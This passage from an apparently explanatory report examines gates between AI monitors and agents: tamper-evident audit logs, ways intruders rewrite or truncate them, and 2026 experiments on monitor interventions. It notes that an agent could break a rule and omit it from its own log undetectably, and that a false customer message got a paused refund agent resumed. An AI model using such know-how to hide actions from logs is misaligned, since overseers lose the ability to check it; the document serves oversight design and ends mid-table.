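Storage is cheap. Shah and Kathrotia's records of agent actions averaged 711 bytes each, without the full text of messages. At that size, a year of the retailer's proposals takes about 750 megabytes, while the flood would produce about 600 megabytes a day. A tight bound on the log makes sense on a small device, or where entries contain personal data that the company shouldn't keep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain retrieved personal data and access credentials, which makes it attractive to thieves. For the retailer, it is probably best to use counters to enforce the limits, export log entries to preserve the evidence, and store messages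 separately under tighter access.

### How hash chains and trees expose changes

A long record is little use if someone can edit it without being noticed. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents keep their logs in a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Neither the refund agent nor the monitor should be able to write to the gate's trail. Cryptography helps in the harder case where an intruder takes over the gate's own machine.

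A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two. If someone changes "permit" to "deny" in entry 300, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

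A hash chain by itself catches only careless tampering. An intruder who can write to the log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. The audit logger in *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, keeps a hash chain in memory, and its check accepts a shortened or even empty log.

The usual remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gate for AI agents, lets operators store this copy where data can be added but not changed. Operators can detect a complete rewrite of the log only by comparing the log with such a copy. If the retailer sent the latest hash to its auditor every hour, an intruder could rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

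Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protect the entries written before a takeover by changing the key each time. An intruder cannot read those entries, or alter or destroy them undetectably. A patent titled *Event auditing system* sets out the steps of what appears to be the same method. In simplified form, for entry i with key kᵢ, the gate computes

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, H(eᵢ ‖ tᵢ₋₁)) and kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).

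Here MAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with the key can compute. The gate writes the entry with its tag tᵢ, derives the next key and erases the old one. A trusted person elsewhere holds the first key and can recompute all the others.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine at entry 500. The intruder gets k₅₀₀ but cannot reverse the hash to obtain k₄₉₉, and so cannot produce valid tags for altered versions of earlier entries. The intruder can still write anything from entry 500 on.

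A hash chain is slow to check, because proving that entry 5 belongs to a log of 1,000 entries means recomputing almost the whole chain. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) instead use a form of Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. With eight entries, the logger hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring pairs of the results, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that entry 3 is present, the logger supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them with entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root. For a log of 1,000 entries, ten hashes are enough.

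Crosby and Wallach also require the logger to prove that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. If an auditor saved the root after four entries, that root is the hash of the left half of the eight-entry tree. The logger supplies the hash of the right half, and the auditor checks that the two hashes combine to produce the new root. Their implementation handled more than 1,750 events a second, according to their presentation, far more than the retailer's gate needs even during the flood. But the method protects only events logged before the logger became dishonest, and only if auditors ask for proofs.

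### Discarding entries without breaking the proof

A bounded record has to delete entries, but deleting an entry from a hash chain makes verification fail, just as tampering would. *aiAuthZ* partly solves this. After a retention period, it erases an entry's encrypted contents, keeps the decision and a hash of the contents, and logs the erasure. The chain still verifies because it never covered the encrypted text. But the system never deletes whole entries, so the log keeps growing.

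A gate with a fixed capacity could write a checkpoint before it discards a block of entries. The checkpoint would contain the root of the block's hash tree, the first and last entry numbers and times, and the number of permissions, denials and referrals. At 1,000 entries a block, a year of the retailer's proposals needs about 1,050 roots, or 34 kilobytes. An auditor can later confirm that an old entry from a backup is genuine if the ten hashes for it were also saved. The gate should also send each checkpoint to outside storage so that an intruder cannot replace it.

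A valid checkpoint proves what the block contained, but not that the gate was right to discard the block. The block's time span helps in judging that, because a normal block spans 8 hours and 20 minutes, and one that spans 100 seconds suggests a flood of entries.

### False entries and missing ones

Cryptography protects the gate's log entries from undetected changes, even if they were false when written. The 14:03:00 entry gives the customer's false message as the reason for resuming, and it still passes verification.

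A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent whose signed and chained log passes verification and shows three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. Zhao cites a preprint, *Hearsay*, that tested this by injecting 28 omissions and fabrications into a log. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

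Zhao proves a general version of this point. If an agent could break a rule, leave that action out of its log, and still present the auditor with the same records as if it had followed every rule, then no method of reading those records can show that it complied. Disproving compliance is easier, since a single confirmed violation is enough.

The retailer might want to claim that the gate never permitted a resume in March before a person had reviewed the pause. One permitted resume with no matching review would disprove this, provided the staff system's log of reviews is complete. To support the claim, the retailer needs a record of every resume that month and a source outside the gate's control that would show whether any are missing. If only the last 8 hours and 20 minutes of records survive, the claim about March will usually be what Zhao calls undecidable.

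For interventions that reach the agent, the outside source can be the agent platform's log. The retailer should check each log against the other. If the platform log shows a resume with no permission in the trail, something such as a maintenance script may have bypassed the gate. A command may have been lost if the trail contains a permission but the platform log shows no matching command.

Denied proposals never reach the platform, so only the monitor can provide a second record of them. If the monitor numbers its proposals and sends a copy of each to separate storage, a gap in the gate's trail becomes visible. This works less well when the monitor is compromised, because it can then invent or omit proposals.

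### Why outcomes mislead

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead readers about whether interventions work. The most obvious mistake is to count a confirmed command as a success. Another review titled *SoK*, by Delong Li and colleagues, covers 139 groups of papers on decision software for networks. Only 54 of these groups report checking the network's final state, although the reviewers' initial agreement on that item was low. In some radio-network records, the measurements first changed before the equipment had acknowledged the command, so it is unclear whether the command caused the change.

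Regression to the mean is harder to spot. A monitor proposes interventions when readings are extreme, and extreme readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever anyone does. Suppose the refund agent makes four mistakes an hour on average, and 30 percent of any deviation from the average carries over into the next hour. The monitor sends a reminder after an hour with ten mistakes. Without the reminder, the expected number in the next hour is

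4 + 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 5.8.

The record shows mistakes falling by 42 percent, from 10 to 5.8, after a reminder that had no effect. If the reminder had confused the agent and caused two extra mistakes, the record would still show a fall, from 10 to 7.8.

Comparing permitted proposals with denied ones does not solve this, because the gate did not choose between them at random. For each proposal, the record can contain only what happened to the host after the decision the gate actually made. It cannot include what the agent would have done without a permitted pause, or what a denied pause would have prevented. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which results anyone can see. It also arises in Li and colleagues' review, where the time needed to serve a rejected request is unknown because nobody served it.

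The gate's criteria for refusing undos make the denied cases differ from the permitted ones. If it denies undos mainly when the agent has already corrected itself, results will be better after denied undos than after permitted ones, even if every permitted undo helped.

Cooldown refusals are a partial exception because they depend on elapsed time. A reminder refused just before a cooldown ends and one permitted just after may concern very similar situations. With enough such pairs, the retailer could compare the outcomes of refused and permitted reminders, though only for agents that had recently received an intervention.

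### Shadow running and randomised permission

The retailer can gather better evidence before it relies on the gate by running it in shadow mode, where the gate records its verdicts but doesn't enforce them. Fatmi lists this as one of Faramesh's modes, and Google recommends a similar dry-run mode. If interventions go ahead regardless of the gate's verdict, the retailer sees how often the gate would have refused them and what they did. If none go ahead, it sees the outcome without intervention, Y(0), for every proposal, including those the gate would have permitted, but never the outcome with intervention, Y(1).

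Because pauses never take effect in shadow mode, the monitor proposes the same pause again every 30 seconds. An hour-long fraud can therefore produce 120 proposals. The retailer should count incidents rather than proposals, or the results will mostly reflect the longest incidents.

Randomised permission can show what happens both with and without an intervention. When a low-risk proposal has passed every check, the gate permits it with a probability of, say, one half and otherwise leaves the host alone. It records the probability and the result of the draw, then measures both groups in the same way. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce is the effect of the intervention.

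The retailer can run such a trial on reminders, because withholding one does little harm, but not on pausing an agent in the middle of a fraud. The trial therefore leaves out the interventions that matter most, and a result for reminders may not apply to them. The retailer also has to leave time between trials, or decide at random once for a whole conversation, because a reminder can keep affecting the agent after the measurement.

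A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how often a reminder helps, meaning that the next hour is free of mistakes. If reminders help in 4 of 10 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 12 to 74 percent. With 40 of 100, it is 30 to 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reminders raise the rate of mistake-free hours from 20 to 40 percent, the retailer needs about 80 cases with reminders and 80 without. At two suitable proposals a day, that takes 80 days, so the trial's entries need to be stored outside the 1,000-entry record.

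### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some companies will not be allowed to keep so short a record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Zhao reports that, after an amendment in July 2026, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

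Articles 19 and 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024 also set a retention period. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A monitor that makes one proposal every 30 seconds would log about 527,000 entries in six months, or about 375 megabytes at 711 bytes each. A record of 1,000 entries would hold about 0.2 percent of them, so it could serve only as a buffer for a longer log.

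A customer-service agent that issues refunds is probably not high-risk under the Act. The same monitor and gate could fall under these duties if they were used with an agent that screens job applicants, and a refused pause would then probably be worth logging. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. The technical standards that may supply these details were unfinished in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

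## Experiments on monitors that intervene

A gate can apply its permission policy correctly and still allow interventions that make the host perform worse. To test whether interventions help, researchers run AI agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor. In five experiments published in 2026, the monitor's effect on task success ranged from a loss of more than 30 percentage points to a gain of more than 20. None of the five had a separate gate between the monitor and the host, so they measure the effects of interventions but not how well a gate blocks bad proposals.

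### An accurate monitor that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small language model as a monitor that reads each step of an agent's run and estimates the probability that the run will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs and tested it on tasks it had not seen. About 94 percent of the time, the monitor gave a higher probability of failure to a step from a failing run than to a step from a successful one.

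The monitor intervenes when its estimate exceeds 60 percent. With rollback, it undoes the agent's latest action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. With append, it leaves the action in place but sends the agent a warning that the action may lead to failure and a request to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested each method with the monitor's raw estimates and with estimates corrected for overconfidence, for a total of four variants. In each run, the agent could take up to 15 actions and the monitor could intervene up to three times.

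The experiments tested three models on 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), 30 tasks for general assistants (GAIA) and 202 tasks in a simulated household (ALFWorld). The table shows success rates averaged over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Without the monitor | With it, across the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
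| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both. The smaller losses on GAIA are uncertain, because a 30-task test can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, with a p-value of 0.014. If this p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, correcting for the four variants would raise it to 0.056.

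A better monitor might not have helped much. A version with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the one with 0.6 billion. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have gained 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, depending on the model. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points.

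### The disruption and recovery criterion

Let p be the share of runs that fail without interventions. Let r be the share of those failing runs that interventions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. Interventions then turn a fraction p·r of all runs from failure to success, and a fraction (1 − p)·d from success to failure. The success rate changes by

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r + p·d > d, which means

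p > d/(r + d).

Suppose interventions rescue 30 percent of failing runs and ruin 10 percent of successful ones. They then raise the overall success rate only if more than 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 25 percent, of runs would fail without help. If 40 percent would fail, interventions raise the success rate by 6 percentage points. If only 10 percent would fail, they lower it by 6 points, because nine times as many runs would succeed without help as would fail.

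A permission policy that only lists allowed interventions does not account for this. Suppose the retailer's agent mishandles 40 percent of complicated disputes and 10 percent of simple order enquiries. With these values of r and d, the gate should permit reminders in disputes and refuse them in enquiries. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, but the retailer first has to measure the three rates for each intervention, kind of task and model that runs the agent.

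The monitor's accuracy affects p. A gate receives proposals only for runs that the monitor flags, so the relevant p is the share of flagged runs that would fail, and r and d also refer to flagged runs. Suppose 10 percent of conversations go wrong, and the monitor flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. About 31 percent of flagged conversations would then go wrong, which is above the threshold. If the monitor instead flagged 30 percent of the others, that share would fall to about 23 percent, and the same reminder would do more harm than good.

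The criterion also counts every success equally. If a rescue is worth G and a ruined run costs L, the threshold becomes

p > dL/(rG + dL).

If the benefit of stopping a fraud is ten times the harm of interrupting a conversation, the threshold in the example falls from 25 percent to about 3 percent. A pause can therefore be worth permitting even if most alarms are false.

When all three rates come from the same runs, the criterion holds by arithmetic, so the useful test is whether rates from a small sample predict later results. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. Their own pilot, with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, gave p = 89 percent, r = 12 percent and d = 56 percent, which put the threshold at 82 percent and predicted a gain. The full test showed gains of 1.1 to 2.8 points. But Qwen succeeds at only about five of every 50 such tasks, so the pilot's estimate of d was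 very rough.

The criterion predicted less well when its rates came from a mixture of tasks. The paper's pooled figures for HotPotQA and GAIA give thresholds of about 37 percent for GLM and 56 percent for Qwen. Both models failed more often than that on GAIA alone (66 percent for GLM and 81 percent for Qwen), so the criterion predicts gains for both, but both did worse in every variant. The pooled counts are also hard to reconcile with the success rates, because MiniMax's 61 rescued and 62 ruined runs should nearly cancel out.

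### Early interventions and false alarms

Vasudev and colleagues report that in every ruined run, the monitor intervened during the agent's first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer but began searching after the monitor intervened. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With interventions, MiniMax gave no answer to 46 percent of the HotPotQA questions, compared with 3 percent without them. The limit of three interventions per run did not prevent this.

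Vasudev and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding interventions before the third step. A gate could easily enforce this by counting steps. The evidence for delay is mixed, however. When the monitor could intervene only after step 5, Qwen scored 53 percent on HotPotQA, compared with 51 percent with an unrestricted monitor and 57 percent with no monitor. On ALFWorld, Qwen scored 4.3 percent with the same restriction and rollback, compared with 5.8 percent with no monitor.

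They also replaced the monitor with random interventions at the same rate. Qwen then scored 49 percent on HotPotQA, only 2 points less than with the trained monitor. They conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all rather than from intervening in the wrong runs.

However, their own figures suggest that false alarms mattered a lot. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the monitor. With the monitor, 78 runs had at least three interventions, and these must have included at least 36 of those 58 questions. The monitor ranked individual steps well, but evidently it still interrupted successful runs. Raising the trigger from 60 to 90 percent didn't solve the problem, since Qwen then scored 48 percent.

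### Keeping an agent to a diagnosis

Interventions did better when they carried specific information about an earlier mistake. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. The model Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of the 261 retail, airline and banking tasks. The paper's system analyses each failed run, writes guidance on what went wrong and gives the agent up to three more attempts.

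Guidance given at the start of an attempt loses its effect over time. Across 173 attempts with such guidance, 99 percent of agents were still following it immediately afterwards, but only 71 percent were by the fifth tool call and fewer than half by the thirteenth. In banking, the share fell below half by the eighth call. These figures count an agent as no longer following the guidance after a single violation, even if it later returns to it.

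A monitor therefore checks the agent after each tool call and each written reply. It looks for repeated calls, drift from the task, unexpected or missing actions, and forgotten guidance. Three guards decide whether it may intervene:

- The evidence guard requires a specific warning sign, along with guidance from an earlier attempt that bears on it.
- The cooldown spaces interventions out, limits how often the monitor can redirect a written reply and blocks duplicate reminders.
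- The minimal-intervention guard picks the least disruptive response, and stops the monitor from intervening once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

These guards perform many of the functions of a gate, although they are part of the same system as the monitor. Most corrections are short notes appended to a tool's result. A stronger correction inserts a message as if the user had written it.

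In banking, guidance alone fixed 39 of 83 failed tasks, and guidance with run-time interventions fixed 49, a gain of 12 percentage points. The interventions fixed 13 tasks that guidance alone did not, but caused three that it had fixed to fail, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). In retail, adding interventions gained one task and lost none, and in the airline tasks it gained two and lost two. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the gain in banking was under 5 points.

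No ablation isolates the cooldown. Zhao and colleagues removed one of the system's two detectors of unusual behaviour, removed its memory of earlier repairs, and switched off run-time intervention altogether. The 12-point gain is therefore the combined effect of the checks, the messages and all three guards. The trial does not show whether spacing out the interventions increased or reduced the number of tasks completed.

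In the logs, the monitor intervened an average of 11.3 times in each of the 13 rescued banking tasks and 29.3 times in each of the three ruined ones. Zhao and colleagues think that repeated warnings around a necessary action made the agent change its plan instead of carrying the action out. A tighter limit on interventions might have prevented that, but three tasks is a very small sample, and a monitor has more reasons to intervene when an agent is already in trouble.

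In this set-up, the benchmark also shows which runs failed, and the agent can attempt the task again. The retailer has neither advantage and may learn about a wrong refund weeks later, when the money is gone.

### Breaking loops in software agents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, monitored agents that fix bugs in real software projects. They represented each run as a graph, in which a repeated action forms a loop. Their monitor intervenes when the agent gets stuck in a loop, departs from the intended order of finding the fault, fixing it and testing the fix, or stays too long in one phase. If the agent is looping or working out of order, the monitor discards its latest step and returns a message explaining the problem. If the agent has stayed too long in a phase, the monitor keeps the step and adds advice.

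They began with 153 runs that had shown such problems, reran the agents without the monitor, and kept the 86 cases in which the problems came back. Interventions cut the share of runs with loops by more than 90 points for each of the three models. Success rates rose too:

| Model | Cases | Success without the monitor | Success with it | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 |
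| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 |

The total number of solved cases rose from about 9 to about 19, but the comparison is uneven. Without the monitor, a case counted as solved only if the agent solved it in all two or three reruns that showed the problem. With the monitor, one success was apparently enough. An agent that solves a task in a third of its attempts succeeds twice in a row only one time in nine. The scoring rule alone could therefore lower a 33 percent success rate to 11 percent, which is about the gap reported for DeepSeek-R1. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

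Part of the drop in loops also comes from how they were measured. When the monitor detects a loop, it deletes the looping step from the recorded run, and Liu and colleagues search that record for loops. The agents probably did loop less, since the messages told them to choose a different next step, but the measured drop overstates the change.

The results are limited evidence of how a general policy would perform because the cases were selected. About nine in ten of them failed without help, so there were few successes for an intervention to disrupt. In the wider set of 4,000 runs, inefficient patterns such as viewing the same file repeatedly also appeared in successful runs. Claude Sonnet 4 showed more of these patterns than the weaker models but solved more tasks. A gate that permitted an intervention at every such pattern would interrupt many runs that were going well.

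### Waiting for evidence to build up

Instead of acting on a single reading, a monitor can wait until several readings point the same way. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, apply this idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. About every 256 tokens, a fast decision model estimates the probability q that a described behaviour is present, for example that the reasoning has reached an answer and keeps rechecking it for no stated reason. A controller adds up the evidence:

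S ← max{0, S + ln(q/(1 − q))}.

Readings above 0.5 raise the score S, and readings below 0.5 lower it. When S first rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder and resets S to zero. If S later reaches a threshold h, the controller takes over, ending the reasoning and steering the answer. With h = 1.5, readings of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 after the reminder bring S to 0.85, 0.44 and 1.83, so the third reading triggers a takeover.

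Adding log-odds treats each reading as separate evidence, even though successive readings mostly cover the same text because the decision model reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time. A misreading is therefore likely to recur. Qian and colleagues partly compensate by setting the threshold h on practice questions. For each threshold, they count the answers that change from right to wrong, then choose the lowest threshold with the smallest count. This minimises ruined runs but gives no credit for rescues.

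For models that recheck too much, the method cut token use by 36 percent with Qwen3-8B and 16 percent with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at about the same accuracy. When questions had missing or contradictory information, Qwen correctly declined to answer 87.2 percent of the time, up from 70.5 percent. However, it also declined 8.0 percent of answerable questions, up from 2.4 percent, and its accuracy on these questions fell from 88.7 to 84.9 percent.

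Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If their share is u, Qwen's overall accuracy changes by 16.7u − 3.8(1 − u) points, which is positive only when u exceeds about 19 percent. Half the test questions were unanswerable, but if only one in twenty were, the same interventions would lower overall accuracy.

Starting with a reminder helped with rechecking but made little difference on unanswerable questions. On a subset of the unanswerable questions, reminders alone raised the share that Qwen declined to answer only from 72 to 74 percent, while takeovers alone raised it to 89 percent and the full method, which uses both, to 92 percent. For rechecking, the full method saved 42 percent of Qwen's tokens, compared with 22 percent for takeovers alone, although accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The rule "use the mildest intervention first" therefore needs testing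 for each problem.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, study a single intervention, stopping a run for good. From 180 past runs of a coding agent, their method learned seven rules about events such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. At each step, X is 1 if any rule matches and 0 otherwise. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

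e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ),

where p₀ is a reference rate of alarms and λ sets how much each step counts. It may stop the run from step 50 onwards, once the score reaches 1/α. With their values (p₀ = 0.78, λ ≈ 0.328 and α = 0.01), an alarm raises the score by 6.6 percent and a quiet step cuts it by 23 percent. The score therefore grows only while more than about 81 percent of steps raise an alarm, and an agent that triggers one at every step can still run for 73 steps.

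On 120 new tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, which saved 34 percent of the tokens. The agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22, but its success rate was 21.6 percent among the runs that continued, compared with 18.3 percent across all runs without the monitor. It used about 24 percent fewer tokens per solved task.

Chen and colleagues also prove limits on how often the method stops a run that needed no intervention. The proof assumes that future runs resemble past ones of the same class, and that the learned monitor changes little when one training run is removed. An update to the agent's model could break the first assumption. With only 34 successful runs in the training data, one of the paper's formulas gives a limit of about 34 percent, even when we assume no instability, use a 90 percent confidence level and ignore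 the betting error. The observed rate was 14 percent (three of 22 cases), which is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 35 percent.

### Why the results differ

Some experiments include enough detail to calculate the same three rates. AgentTether starts with an agent that already has guidance from its failed run.

| Experiment | Failing without intervention (p) | Rescued (r) | Ruined (d) | Threshold | Change in success |
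|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues, Qwen on HotPotQA, one pass | 42% | 17% | 19% | 53% | −4 points |
| Vasudev and colleagues, Qwen on ALFWorld, pilot | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% | +5 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, banking | 53% | 30% | 8% | 21% | +12 points |
| Chen and colleagues, stopping runs | 82% | 0% | 14% | 100% | −2.5 points |

The failure rate explains the difference between the first two rows. On ALFWorld, interventions ruined more than half of the few successful runs but still helped overall, because nearly all runs were failing. The last row has a threshold of 100 percent because stopping a run can't rescue it. The reason to permit stopping has to be what it saves, such as tokens or refunds.

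A likely reason for the banking result's unusually high rescue rate and low ruin rate is the content of the messages. Vasudev and colleagues told the agent only that it might be failing, whereas Zhao and colleagues told it what had gone wrong in an earlier attempt at the same task. Longer messages without new evidence didn't reliably help. When Vasudev and colleagues had each agent's own model write an explanation of the warning, Qwen's score rose from 50 to 54 percent, still below its score without the monitor, and MiniMax's fell from 37 to 25 percent. The retailer's monitor will usually have no earlier attempt to draw on, so its reminders may work more like the generic warnings unless they can cite a definite fact, such as a duplicate refund.

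Chance also accounts for some of the rescued and ruined runs. Keeping the better of two unmonitored Qwen runs on HotPotQA would add 11 points. That gain is half the share of questions on which the two runs differ, so about 22 questions in 100 fail in one run and succeed in the other without any intervention. The four-point loss in the first row of the table comes from 7 rescued and 11 ruined runs, so it could easily be due to chance. MiniMax's losses are much too large to be explained by chance.

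For the retailer, these experiments are most relevant to reminders, undoing a step and stopping the agent. None of them tests a pause that holds the agent until a person has reviewed the case. Such a pause can succeed by preventing a fraudulent refund even if it leaves the customer's request unfinished, but a trial that scored only completed tasks would count that as a ruined run.

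## Experiments on gates

A direct test of a gate would run the same monitor with and without the gate, then count how many harmful and useful interventions the gate blocked. Two experiments from 2026 gate a monitor's proposals, one on a Kubernetes cluster and one on a load balancer, but neither includes a run without the gate. Three others gate an AI agent's own actions, but they are still useful here because a monitor's gate can also contain checks that alter a proposal, rely on a language model, or miss some routes to the host.

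### Repairing a Kubernetes cluster

Habibi and Leon-Garcia gate a monitor's proposals. In ARBITER, the monitor is the planner, which runs on fixed rules or a language model, and the gate caps each of its four interventions:

| Intervention | Limit per proposal |
|---|---|
| Add copies of a service | One copy |
| Raise the processor allowance | 0.1 of a processor |
| Evict running copies | One copy |
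| Return to an earlier software version | No added capacity |

Operators can also exclude targets from all proposals. A proposal needs approval if its stated confidence is below a threshold, which is 95 percent in the deployed controller. The planner supplies this confidence, so a planner that always output 99 percent would never trigger the rule.

The gate's last check before execution confirms that enough resource quota remains, an eviction would leave enough copies running, and not too many other interventions are in progress. Operators can also restrict interventions to a maintenance window.

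The software runs an extra check on proposals from a language model. When an application's front end responds slowly, the cause is often another service that it calls. If the request traces point to such a service, the software refuses to submit a proposal to add copies or processor time to any other service.

ARBITER automatically reverses an added copy or a changed allowance if the copies stop being ready for longer than a grace period.

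The live trials used a four-machine cluster running a benchmark social network of about 25 services. Each condition ran five times.

| Fault | Kubernetes' standard autoscaler | ARBITER with fixed rules | ARBITER with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software version wastes processor time | Added copies of the faulty version, 5 of 5 | Restored the old version, 5 of 5 | No live run |
| New software version adds a delay | Took no action, 5 of 5 | Restored the old version, 5 of 5 | No live run |
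| Overload slows a service behind the front end | Never acted on that service | Acted on it, 5 of 5 | Acted on it, 5 of 5 |
| Another program overloads a machine | Evicted no copies | Evicted one copy, 5 of 5 | No live run |

The version rollbacks worked, and ARBITER needed about 80 seconds on average. When the faulty version only added a delay, the service kept handling 398 of the 400 requests sent each second with ARBITER, compared with 183 with the autoscaler.

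The other two faults show that a gate can permit the intended intervention without the service getting faster. When the overload was behind the front end, the language model's proposals reached the right service every time. But 99 percent of requests finished within 4.4 seconds (median of the five runs), compared with 3.1 seconds under the autoscaler and 2.4 seconds with fixed rules. Habibi and Leon-Garcia attribute the model's longer times to the extra call to the model, which took about four seconds in replays. For the overloaded machine, 99 percent of requests finished within 112 seconds with the autoscaler and a guarded eviction, and within 103 seconds with the autoscaler alone. Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim only that the evictions followed the safety procedure, not that they improved performance.

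Five successes in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent. The runs also repeated a few prepared faults, so they provide little evidence about faults the designers did not anticipate.

### What the repair trials say about the gate

The live trials provide more evidence about the planners than about the gate. The experiment's software automatically approved every plan that passed validation, so no person judged any of them. In the trial with the language model, the extra check would have blocked any attempt to resize or add copies of the wrong service. The model's five correct targets therefore don't show that it would have chosen correctly without the check.

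The trials also provide limited evidence about ARBITER's own rollback, because ARBITER recorded the ten version rollbacks and five evictions as successes without monitoring what happened next. The request rates give independent evidence of recovery after the version rollbacks but not after the evictions. The service handled 561 requests a second with evictions and 620 with the autoscaler alone.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested the validator separately on 78 answers that three Claude models gave to recorded situations. It allowed 77 and denied one, which asked for three additional copies when the limit was one. Few of these answers broke a rule, so the 77 approvals mostly reflect how well the models followed the format.

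Some of the permitted proposals were also poor. In one recorded situation, an overloaded neighbour was slowing a service, and the best repair was to evict a copy. An early version of the prompt did not describe eviction, and all three models chose something else until Habibi and Leon-Garcia corrected the prompt. Since the validator denied only one of the 78 answers, it must have allowed at least two of those three answers. The fixed-rule planner made a similar mistake when it chose to add processor time, which would not have removed the neighbour.

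The validator also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, including commands to delete a whole section of the cluster, requests for 99 copies or 50 processors, broken formatting and empty messages. This is good evidence that the code enforces its own rules. A fixed list can reject the inputs described, just as it can reject the retailer's account freeze and 20-step undo. None of them resembles the resume at 14:03:00, which was a permitted intervention with a false reason.

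### Isolating faulty servers

Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) also gate a monitor's proposals in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*. HAProxy is a load balancer, software that spreads requests among servers. Every ten seconds, a language model reads each server's error rate and may propose changing the server's share of traffic, isolating it, or returning it to service.

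Their gate caps each step at three actions, one isolation, and a change of 50 points in a server's traffic weight, which runs from 1 to 100. It drops surplus actions and reduces larger weight changes to 50 points.

Chauhan and Pendyala compared 15 openly available models with a policy of never intervening, in 224 runs with models and 16 without. Each run lasted ten minutes and used a fleet of three, five, seven or nine servers. Half the no-intervention runs had no faulty servers, to show the best achievable result. All other runs had the same fault: about a third of the servers returned errors on 5 percent of requests throughout the run.

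Models with more than roughly 3 billion active parameters (those used for each token) typically cut the errors that clients saw by about 88 percent. Smaller models were unreliable. With the larger models, the 99th-percentile response time rose from 18 to 49 milliseconds because the remaining servers had to carry all the traffic.

Letting models reason before answering did not improve the result. The median reduction in errors was 86.3 percent with reasoning and 86.6 percent without it. One model on its highest reasoning setting took 18 seconds per decision instead of 10 and completed fewer than half of its planned decisions. At that setting it reduced errors by 74 percent, compared with 88 percent on the two lower settings.

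### What the caps did and did not prevent

The gate intervened in only 1.63 percent of steps:

| Cap | Steps on which a proposal exceeded it, of 11,889 |
|---|---|
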